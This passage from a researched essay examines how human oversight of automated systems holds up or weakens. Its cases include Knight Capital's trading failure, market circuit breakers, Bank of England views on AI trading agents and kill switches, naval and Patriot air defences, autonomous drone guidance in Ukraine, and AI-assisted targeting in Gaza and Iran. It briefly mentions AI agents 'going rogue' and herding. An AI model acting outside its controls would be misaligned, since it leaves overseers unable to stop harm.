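The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires automatic limits, so it had a reason to stress that Knight lacked them, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Still, a simple lack of people doesn't easily explain why the trading went on for 45 minutes while senior staff watched. Branwen's reading fits Knight's preparation much better than its response.

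### Limits set in advance

The SEC had adopted that rule, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, a year before Knight's failure. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that are clearly mistaken or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. As part of the settlement, Knight agreed to pay an independent consultant to review its controls, including the automatic link between its capital limits and its orders.

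After the flash crash, regulators also worked with the exchanges on limits for the whole market. In June 2010 they began testing a *circuit breaker*, an automatic trading halt, for each stock in the S&P 500, and in September they extended the test to about 1,000 large companies and some funds. They also considered price bands, which would block trades outside a set range without stopping other trades, and new thresholds for the halts that cover all US stocks at once. No market-wide halt had been triggered on May 6. The price bands and new thresholds took effect in 2013.

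| Automatic limit | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Logic for the E-mini | Stop orders would move the price by more than 6 index points | Pauses trading for 5 seconds, then reopens with an auction |
| Circuit breaker for one stock, as tested in 2010 | The price changes by 10% within 5 minutes | Pauses trading in that stock for 5 minutes |
| Price band | A trade would take place outside a set price range | Blocks that trade and lets others continue |
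| Broker's limits under the Market Access Rule | An order looks mistaken or would exceed a credit or capital limit | Blocks the order before it reaches the exchange |

On May 6, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. A price band of that width around the 2:40 price would have allowed those trades and blocked the ones at a penny or $100,000.

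None of these measures requires a person to approve an order before it goes out. A five-minute pause gives traders some time to think, which they use to decide whether to return to the market. In their 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues likewise recommended more short automatic pauses followed by coordinated reopenings.

Like the London exchange's own checks, the Market Access Rule applies to every firm, so careful brokers should lose less ground to careless ones. This depends on brokers following the rule. Knight's case shows how human supervision of automatic limits can become a formality. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and found them satisfactory without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. He didn't notice a mistake in its wording,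 which certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it did comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error.

Automatic limits also tend to catch only the problems that somebody expected. Knight's router capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders like the 212 that customers had sent before the market opened. In October 2011, another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

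### AI agents and the decisions people still make

The programs behind both failures followed fixed instructions. An AI agent could take over some of the broader decisions, such as how to sell a large holding, that people kept when they stopped approving individual orders. In *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech to other central bankers, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for everything such agents do was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) reported this as a change of position for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules could handle the risks of AI.

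Breeden worries that agents from different firms might respond to the same event in the same way and worsen a fall in prices. The Bank is running simulations with other institutions to find which features of an agent's design encourage this herding. She mentioned a kill switch as one possible safeguard, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This would extend the approach regulators took after 2010.

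Some people in the industry doubt that these safeguards will be enough. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of experts from banks, technology companies and universities, who spoke for themselves rather than their employers. Some said that AI agents may shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers become harder to use. Others pointed out that switching off a system could block payments that people depend on. Members also thought that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms move agents from back-office work to dealing with the market.

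Programs have traded for decades, and the consortium discussed whether any of this is new. One difference is that an AI agent may respond differently to the same situation on different occasions. Knight could have found its fault by testing the old code in 2005, because the missing counter would have made the code fail every time. A successful test is weaker evidence of what an AI agent will do next time, so safety depends more on limiting the agent's actions.

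The members also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure is. Some suggested that firms are investing quickly because they expect an advantage from being first. Others questioned whether being first matters as much in finance as it does in technology, since access to good data may matter more than adopting AI quickly. Smaller firms seemed more willing to move fast, and members thought the pressure to do so could leave these firms little time to develop proper controls.

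Agents have not yet taken over much trading. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Online shoppers have so far mostly used agents for recommendations and made the purchases themselves, although technology and payment companies are working to automate purchasing too. If they succeed, regulators will have to settle how a customer can authorise many purchases at once and who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

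Human traders also expect to keep their jobs for some time. They gave two reasons in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026): the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but it fits Breeden's description of what firms are doing. Greater speed does little to overcome either obstacle, because people on the other side of a deal don't trust an agent more for being faster, and a faster agent that goes wrong can lose money more quickly than Knight's router did.

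## Missile defences and drones that fire without individual approval

A warship that reacts too slowly to a missile may sink, so navies let some weapons fire without individual approval. Since 1980, the US Navy has had guns that can select and shoot at incoming missiles on their own. On land, crews of the Patriot missile system can also set it to fire automatically, and in Ukraine some drones steer themselves through the last part of an attack. American air defences have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft both with and without human approval, and these cases provide some evidence of how well that approval prevents such mistakes.

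### Boyd's loop

The usual military argument for speed rests on the *OODA loop*, a model of combat developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Each side keeps repeating four steps:

1. *Observe*: a pilot sees an enemy aircraft begin to turn.
2. *Orient*: the pilot makes sense of the turn, using training, experience and expectations about the enemy.
3. *Decide*: the pilot chooses to turn inside it.
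4. *Act*: the pilot turns, which gives the enemy something new to observe.

If one pilot completes a cycle in two seconds and the other takes three, after six seconds the first has acted three times and the second twice. The slower pilot increasingly responds to a position the enemy has already left. In *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he gave and revised for years, Boyd advised commanders to get inside the opponent's loop until the opponent was too confused to respond sensibly.

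People who apply the model to AI often simplify it to the claim that the side with the faster cycle wins. This is Branwen's argument about slow steps, applied to an enemy instead of a business rival, with the human decision as the slow step.

Boyd's own work only partly supports that version. He considered orientation the most important step because it shapes what people notice and which actions occur to them. An air defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile gains nothing from acting on the mistake sooner. Boyd also stressed surprise and deception, which disrupt the enemy's orientation and can succeed even if one's own side is no faster. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a detailed study of Boyd's ideas, argued that the popular emphasis on speed is too narrow.

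Speed should therefore matter most when orientation is easy, as when something is flying straight at a ship just above the waves, and less when it is hard to tell what the object is.

### How long a ship has

Missiles that skim the sea stay hidden behind the curve of the Earth until they are close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see one is roughly:

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The formula accounts for air bending radar waves slightly, which lets a radar detect objects a little beyond the visible horizon. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds, and one flying at 850 metres a second takes 33 seconds.

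The crew can't spend all of that time thinking, because the ship's own missile has to fly out and meet the attacker. Suppose it averages 1 kilometre a second and leaves T seconds after the radar first sees an attacker flying at v kilometres a second. If x is the distance from the ship at which they meet, in kilometres, then:

x = (28 − vT) / (1 + v)

| Delay before the ship fires | Where it meets a missile flying at 300 m/s | Where it meets a missile flying at 850 m/s | Time left if the shot at the faster missile misses |
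|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 19.2 km away | 10.5 km away | 12 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 16.9 km away | 5.9 km away | 7 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 14.6 km away | 1.4 km away | Under 2 seconds |

A crew that takes 30 seconds instead of 10 to respond lets the slower missile get less than 5 kilometres closer and can still try again. The same 20-second delay against the faster missile uses up almost the whole margin. A real ship would do worse than this simple calculation suggests, because its radar needs a few moments to confirm that it has detected a missile rather than a wave or a bird.

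The problem is harder when several missiles arrive at once. If an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each shot and six of the slower missiles appear together, the last one has flown 18 of its 28 kilometres before the officer approves a shot at it. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes special allowance for defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are too fast or too numerous.

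But the time available also depends on equipment. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres away. If the aircraft relayed the detection, the ship would have more than four and a half minutes even against the faster missile. A navy can gain time for human judgement this way, though aircraft are expensive and cannot always be overhead.

The attack on the frigate USS *Stark* is the standard example of the danger of reacting too slowly. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had not set the ship's automatic gun to fire by itself. But they had also misjudged the jet, which they had been watching on radar and had not treated as a threat. Either automatic fire or more suspicion of the jet might have helped.

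### Choosing the automatic mode in advance

The *Stark*'s gun was a Phalanx, a six-barrelled weapon with its own radars and computer. An engagement in automatic mode goes roughly as follows:

1. One radar searches for objects flying towards the ship.
2. The computer uses an object's speed and course to work out whether it could hit the ship.
3. A second radar follows the most urgent target closely.
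4. The gun fires, at up to 75 rounds a second in recent versions.
5. The radar tracks the bullets as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim.
6. The gun stops once the target is no longer a threat, and the search continues.

The crew can instead choose a mode in which the gun finds and tracks the target but waits for an operator to fire. This mode has limited value in the situations the Phalanx was built for, because the gun's useful range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile at 850 metres a second crosses in less than two seconds. When the gun fires automatically, an operator can in principle stop it and is therefore formally on the loop, but the engagement may be over before the operator has understood it.

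The captain makes the important decision earlier, when considering whether an attack is likely and what else is flying nearby. The gun can't correct a mistake in that judgement, because it does not check whether a target is friendly. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The gun's short range limits the harm from such errors, since an airliner at cruising height, for example, is far out of reach.

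Aegis, the combat system on many American cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles that fly much further, so its mistakes can be much worse. It also gives the crew finer control over what the ship may do by itself. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the system in *Army of None* (2018). Officers write rules, known as doctrine, for how the ship should respond to each type of threat. A rule might cover any object flying low and fast towards the ship from a certain direction without a friendly identification signal. For each type of threat, the officers can require a person to carry out the steps, let the system prepare the shot and wait for a person's approval, or let it fire by itself. They can also block all firing with a physical switch.

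With a doctrine rule, officers decide in advance what the ship may shoot, while they have time to argue about it.

An essay in War on the Rocks, a website about defence policy, defends this way of thinking. It argues that the term "loop" falsely suggests that people continuously oversee weapons in combat, when they don't do so even with many conventional weapons. It instead emphasises the judgement of whoever authorises force before the weapon is deployed. That is a fair account of a ship expecting an attack in open water, but it is less reassuring in crowded airspace, where the officer who writes a rule can't know everything that will match it hours later.

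### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a land-based system of radars, computers and missiles that defends troops and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles (missiles that arc high and then fall towards their target). Crews can let it fire by itself or require a person to approve each shot. Crowded airspace was the problem for Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people aboard.

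On March 23 a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the classification rules were very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles that existed worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the Patriot battery lacked one of the sets of codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to check with anyone else.

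The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming at them, received no friendly signal and fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's course changed. A slower decision would probably have been better, but the crew had no way of knowing that, and if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

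The other shootdown happened on April 2 and involved a US Navy F/A-18. By Scharre's account, the Patriot network displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning prepare to fire but don't fire yet. People were supposed to decide whether to fire, but they had not understood that the battery, which was in automatic mode, would fire once its launchers were ready. It fired, and the missiles hit the F/A-18.

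In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft worked poorly. Batteries also often did not have the same picture of the sky as other forces. The board criticised the practice of running Patriot largely automatically, with operators who had learned to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for, but in Iraq about 60 Patriot units faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions.

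When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, even a very accurate computer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one mission in 1,000 and never misses a real missile. Over about 41,000 friendly missions and 9 missile attacks, it would raise 41 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so 82% of its warnings would be wrong. A crew trained to expect nearly every warning to be real would trust them too readily. After the system killed friendly pilots, the board that reviewed it recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

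That recommendation is difficult to put into practice, according to John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years. The army asked him to study the operators' part in the shootdowns, and he summarised his conclusions in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Designers had automated whatever they could and left people to supervise the rest, without asking whether people could do that job well. Most of the time the operators had nothing to do but watch. The army trained them mainly in fixed drills, which taught them to follow the machine's recommendations without question.

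Hawley concluded that requiring a person's approval does little if that person has not learned to judge the machine. Operators need long, realistic practice that includes cases where the computer is wrong. This training is expensive and only occasionally proves useful, and armies often move people between jobs. Hawley spent his career studying human performance, so his emphasis on training is unsurprising, but the British inquiry independently found that the crew had practised responding to generic threats more than spotting false alarms. His account also resembles Anthropic's findings about paid testers who approved dangerous commands.

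### People in charge on the *Vincennes*

People can also get such decisions wrong when the computer is right. On July 3, 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew of the *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. They sent several radio warnings and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers then authorised two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

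Aegis was not in an automatic firing mode. US Navy investigators later examined its records, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft, because an operator's equipment was still picking up signals from the airport.

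Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. That is more than twice as long as a ship has against the slower missile in the earlier example, though he was also directing a gun battle. The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led crew members to distort what their screens displayed without realising it. It also didn't help that the large display Rogers used left out altitude, which the investigators recommended adding. A navy examining its own ship has an interest in a sympathetic explanation, but the most important fact, that the airliner was climbing, comes from recorded data.

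Boyd's emphasis on orientation fits this case well, because the crew had decided what was happening before they looked closely, and more data did not correct them. The case also weakens the assumption that an approval step always makes a weapon safer. It is impossible to say whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner. A rule that required a fast, descending aircraft would not have matched Flight 655, but a rule that covered every unidentified aircraft approaching the ship might have.

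Still, the three shootdowns suggest that neither people nor machines are always more reliable. The Tornado's crew died because people trusted a computer that was wrong, the F/A-18's pilot because people did not know what the computer would do, and the airliner's passengers because people misread the computer's correct output. In each case, people lacked an accurate understanding of the aircraft or the system, and neither a faster machine nor an extra approval would have reliably provided it.

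### Losing the link in Ukraine

Drones give armies a different reason to remove people from the decision to fire, because an enemy can attack the communications link between a drone and its operator. Operators need that link because they usually stay far away for their own safety. Sending people into danger can also lead to large rescue operations. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

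CSIS reports that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Many are small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. The pilot's commands and the video travel by radio, and jammers drown out both signals with noise on the same frequencies.

A jammer has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the pilot is, because the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. The signal from a jammer 500 metres from the drone arrives 400 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. The drone also descends at the end of its flight, and hills and buildings can then block the pilot's signal. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last stretch, when the pilot most needs to steer.

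Onboard guidance deals with this as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while the link still works.
2. The pilot finds a target in the video, such as a truck, and marks it.
3. The drone's computer stores what the target looks like and follows it from one video frame to the next.
4. If the link fails, the computer keeps steering towards the target until the drone hits it.

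A person has still chosen this particular truck, so a human has approved the attack in the ordinary sense. But nobody can call it off if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck in the last ten seconds, or if the computer confuses the truck with a similar one. Guided missiles that need no further instructions after launch have had the same weakness for decades.

The military gain seems to be large. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, estimated in an earlier report for the same institute in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and conditions at the front vary widely, but even half that improvement would give both armies a strong reason to adopt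 the technology.

Armies can also beat jamming without reducing human control. Both sides fly drones that unroll a hair-thin optical fibre behind them, and radio noise doesn't affect the signal inside it. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission. Still, its wide use suggests that armies will keep a person in control when a practical method exists.

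### Do drones already choose their own targets?

Much less is publicly known about drones that pick a target without a person. According to CSIS, *automatic target recognition*, in which software spots likely targets in a video, is routine in Ukraine. By itself, this only helps the pilot. But connecting the same software directly to the guidance system would be a fairly small technical step, and the drone could then attack whatever it recognised without a person choosing the target.

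Some manufacturers and officials say that drones have already attacked without a human approving each target. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had done so on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. Saker has a commercial interest in its claim, and captured hardware can show what a drone is able to do more than what its users allow it to do. Observers on the ground also can't tell whether a drone chose its own target or its pilot chose it before losing the link.

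CSIS is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. It first says that nobody has, with Russia's V2U coming closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and that the United States must therefore start experimenting. The two statements may partly reflect different definitions. Under the stricter one, a drone must plan a route, navigate without GPS, find a target and decide how to strike it, and a drone could choose its own target without doing all of these. But CSIS makes the stronger claim when arguing for faster American work, and the more cautious claim fits the public evidence better. Machines that choose their targets have probably fought in Ukraine, but there is no good public evidence that they do so routinely.

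### Speed, lost links and too few operators

The need for speed largely explains why naval guns fire without individual approval, but it explains Ukraine's drones less well. A small drone may take many minutes to reach the front, and a pilot watching a truck through its camera usually has time to decide whether to strike. If the link fails, the pilot's decision cannot reach the drone, however quickly it is made.

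This difference affects what might keep people involved. A better radio, a fibre-optic cable or a relay aircraft can restore a lost link and return the decision to a person, but none of these would help an operator approve a Phalanx burst in two seconds. The case for autonomous weapons in War on the Rocks likewise rests on the prospect of fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If the main problem there is distance and jamming, an army could require human approval whenever a link exists and allow independent action only when it doesn't. The enemy would then partly control how often people were in the loop, because it could jam the link.

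A shortage of people also creates pressure to automate. According to CSIS, a typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. An army short of soldiers can't easily add people to approve strikes, so it has to get more out of each operator, and CSIS says software is the only way to do that.

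Software can save labour while leaving the decision to strike to a person. It can plan routes, keep drones from colliding and hold a drone in position while the pilot does something else. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors so that units share one picture of the battlefield. If the only change is that operators spend less time flying, they might make better decisions about which strikes to approve.

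It is dangerous for one person to supervise many drones, because they may all find targets at once. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to judge a target and ten drones each find one in the same minute. Judging all ten properly takes five minutes. By then some of the targets will have moved, so the operator will either miss them or approve them too quickly. This time pressure comes from having too few operators, since no single drone needed a fast decision. Similar arithmetic applies to the lists of targets that software prepares for human approval in air campaigns.

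Competition still drives these changes, because each side jams the other's drones and adds guidance to its own in response to jamming. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that some senior American military leaders expect to have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that rivalry weakens human control, but only limited evidence that militaries remove humans because humans are slow.

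### Where policy stands

The 2023 US directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot and, according to War on the Rocks, bans no type of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised defences that protect crewed ships or bases from very fast or very large attacks are exempt from this review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the new version has come out. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

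The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for it to begin operating is October 1, 2027, and that its mission emphasises large numbers of cheap drones.

In Geneva on November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The agreed text uses the word "elaborate" because some countries would not accept "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The countries have not yet decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

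## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: approval kept but shortened

The Geneva talks are about weapons that choose their own targets. In two recent wars, AI instead helped people choose targets: Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Officers still had to approve the strikes in both wars, but several accounts suggest that approval sometimes became a formality.

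### From sensor data to a strike

A planned air strike comes at the end of a long process. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from a British defence research institute, describes how such a process generally works:

1. *Collection*: drones, satellites, radars and phone intercepts produce far more data than analysts could read.
2. *Processing*: software sorts the data and picks out things that might matter, such as a vehicle or a rocket launch.
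3. *Analysis*: other models compare these findings with known faces, voices or radio signals and estimate how likely a match is. An analyst decides whether the match is good enough, ideally after confirming it with a different kind of evidence.
4. *Planning*: people choose the weapon, time and place. Software can suggest options and estimate how many civilians would die.
5. *Approval*: a commander, usually with legal advice, decides whether the expected military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians.
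6. *Assessment*: after the strike, analysts work out what it hit and whom it killed.

By the time a commander is asked to approve a strike, the analysis usually looks complete, and any mistake in it can be hard to notice. RUSI considers analysis arguably the stage where human involvement matters most. Someone also has to set in advance how certain a match must be. Lowering that threshold from 95% to 80%, for example, would produce more targets, including more wrong ones, even if the approval process stayed the same.

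### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The most detailed account of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli program for finding suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the program had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The army often bombed people at home at night, with their families present, because they were easier to find there.

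The officers also said Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit got that figure by checking a random sample of the program's choices. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people didn't belong on the list. A 20-second check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man who had nothing to do with Hamas. The 10% also excludes the many relatives and neighbours who could be killed even when the target was correct. Commanders reportedly had a fixed allowance of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

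The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to *The Guardian*. The IDF said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as only a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures required a separate estimate of civilian harm for each target.

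The argument resumed in September 2026, when the film *NAZA* accused the military of handing its discretion to AI. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions. It added that a set number of acceptable civilian deaths never made approval automatic, and that the air force had sometimes redirected missiles in flight because civilians had appeared.

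Some of this disagreement may come from the difference between rules and practice. The IDF described what analysts are supposed to do, and the officers described what they did, so the army could have required independent review even if the actual reviews took 20 seconds. But the two sides do contradict each other about what Lavender was for. RUSI notes that outsiders can't settle this without access to the army's systems, but that the large number of strikes suggests people did not thoroughly analyse each target. That inference is reasonable. The 20-second figure is weaker evidence because it is one anonymous officer's description of their own work, not a measured average.

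### A thousand targets in a day

The American military used the Maven Smart System in Iran. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for militant hideouts, and the data company Palantir now makes it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest which unit should attack a target, with which weapons and from which direction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and can now go from finding a target to attacking it on one screen.

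In late 2024 Maven began using Anthropic's AI model Claude. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but it continued to use AI for targeting and recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

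*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. The time available to consider each target depends on how many people were approving targets in parallel. Ten people would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred would each have had about 2.4 hours. The Pentagon does not appear to have said how many people approved targets.

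Much of the work could also have happened before the first day, since Washington, unlike Iran, knew when the war would start. The rate of strikes is therefore a poor measure of how long people spent considering them. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who studies military technology, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small".

### The school in Minab

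One strike on the first day hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

The school's site had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence had not recorded its conversion to civilian use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy, the intended target, had historically been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why the information was out of date.

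But the military's platform for preparing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to CNN's sources as summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Harici adds that a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. In the July 2026 CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen says that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

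Whether AI contributed is still in dispute. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports, citing US officials, blame over-reliance on AI, the old intelligence and ignored warnings. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, which is compatible with Bloomberg's report because an officer could have approved Maven's recommendation. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

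If CNN's account is right, automation bias doesn't explain Minab well, because the software flagged the problem and commanders went ahead anyway. Commentators often use automation bias to explain cases like this. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output.

Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs the campaign, has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A better check should find more outdated records, but it may not prevent another Minab if commanders can dismiss its results as they dismissed the earlier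 alerts. An automatic limit that kept a target off the list until somebody had verified it would be harder to ignore. It isn't clear whether the new check works that way.

Human review after strikes also weakened. Analysts normally review all the available intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but Cohen's sources said the Pentagon had not ordered such a review for Minab by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. In Gaza, +972 reported that the army had stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, an army can keep using a bad source of information without realizing it is bad.

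### Planes in the air

In the spring of 2026, an American analyst who had used AI reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The report was entirely false, but US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Keating adds that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and that one source thought the incident "almost started a war".

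Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias but acknowledges that outsiders don't know how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The analyst may have trusted the AI too much or just used a new tool carelessly.

Split-second decisions probably played little part in the incident. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day, so the military should have had hours, perhaps days, to check where the claim came from. A reason to doubt the report would have helped the people who approved the operation more than a few extra minutes to read it.

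### What overloaded officers may do

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, expect hurried approval from any military that keeps people inside a process running at machine speed. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they compare the approving officer to the heroine of an old television comedy. Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that moves too fast, so she hides the ones she misses in her hat and blouse. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

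Hill and Gerras argue that more sensors, more autonomous weapons and closer links between them will produce decisions faster than people can consider them. Each delay makes later decisions more out of date. Officers can't slow the process, colleagues who might help are just as busy, and military culture discourages giving up. Hill and Gerras therefore expect officers to improvise, for example by:

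- *bundling* decisions, such as approving thirty strikes at once without knowing much about any of them;
- *deferring* to the AI, by accepting its recommendations without the required review;
- *altering its settings* without permission, so that it shows them less information or handles more decisions by itself.

All of these would leave a person formally in the loop while the machine made the real choice. They could also cause problems in other parts of the system that depend on those decisions. Hill and Gerras conclude that military AI able to make lethal decisions without human intervention is "probably inevitable", though they take no pleasure in saying so.

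The reports from Gaza match some of this. The army's general permission to adopt Lavender's lists resembles bundling, and Hill and Gerras quote an officer who described adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". But Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to cut corners on their own, whereas the reported shortcuts in Gaza and Iran came largely from above. The Israeli army allowed officers to skip the raw intelligence, and senior American commanders decided to bypass the warnings. Commanders can forbid the shortcuts they permitted, so this problem is easier to fix than a limit on how fast people think.

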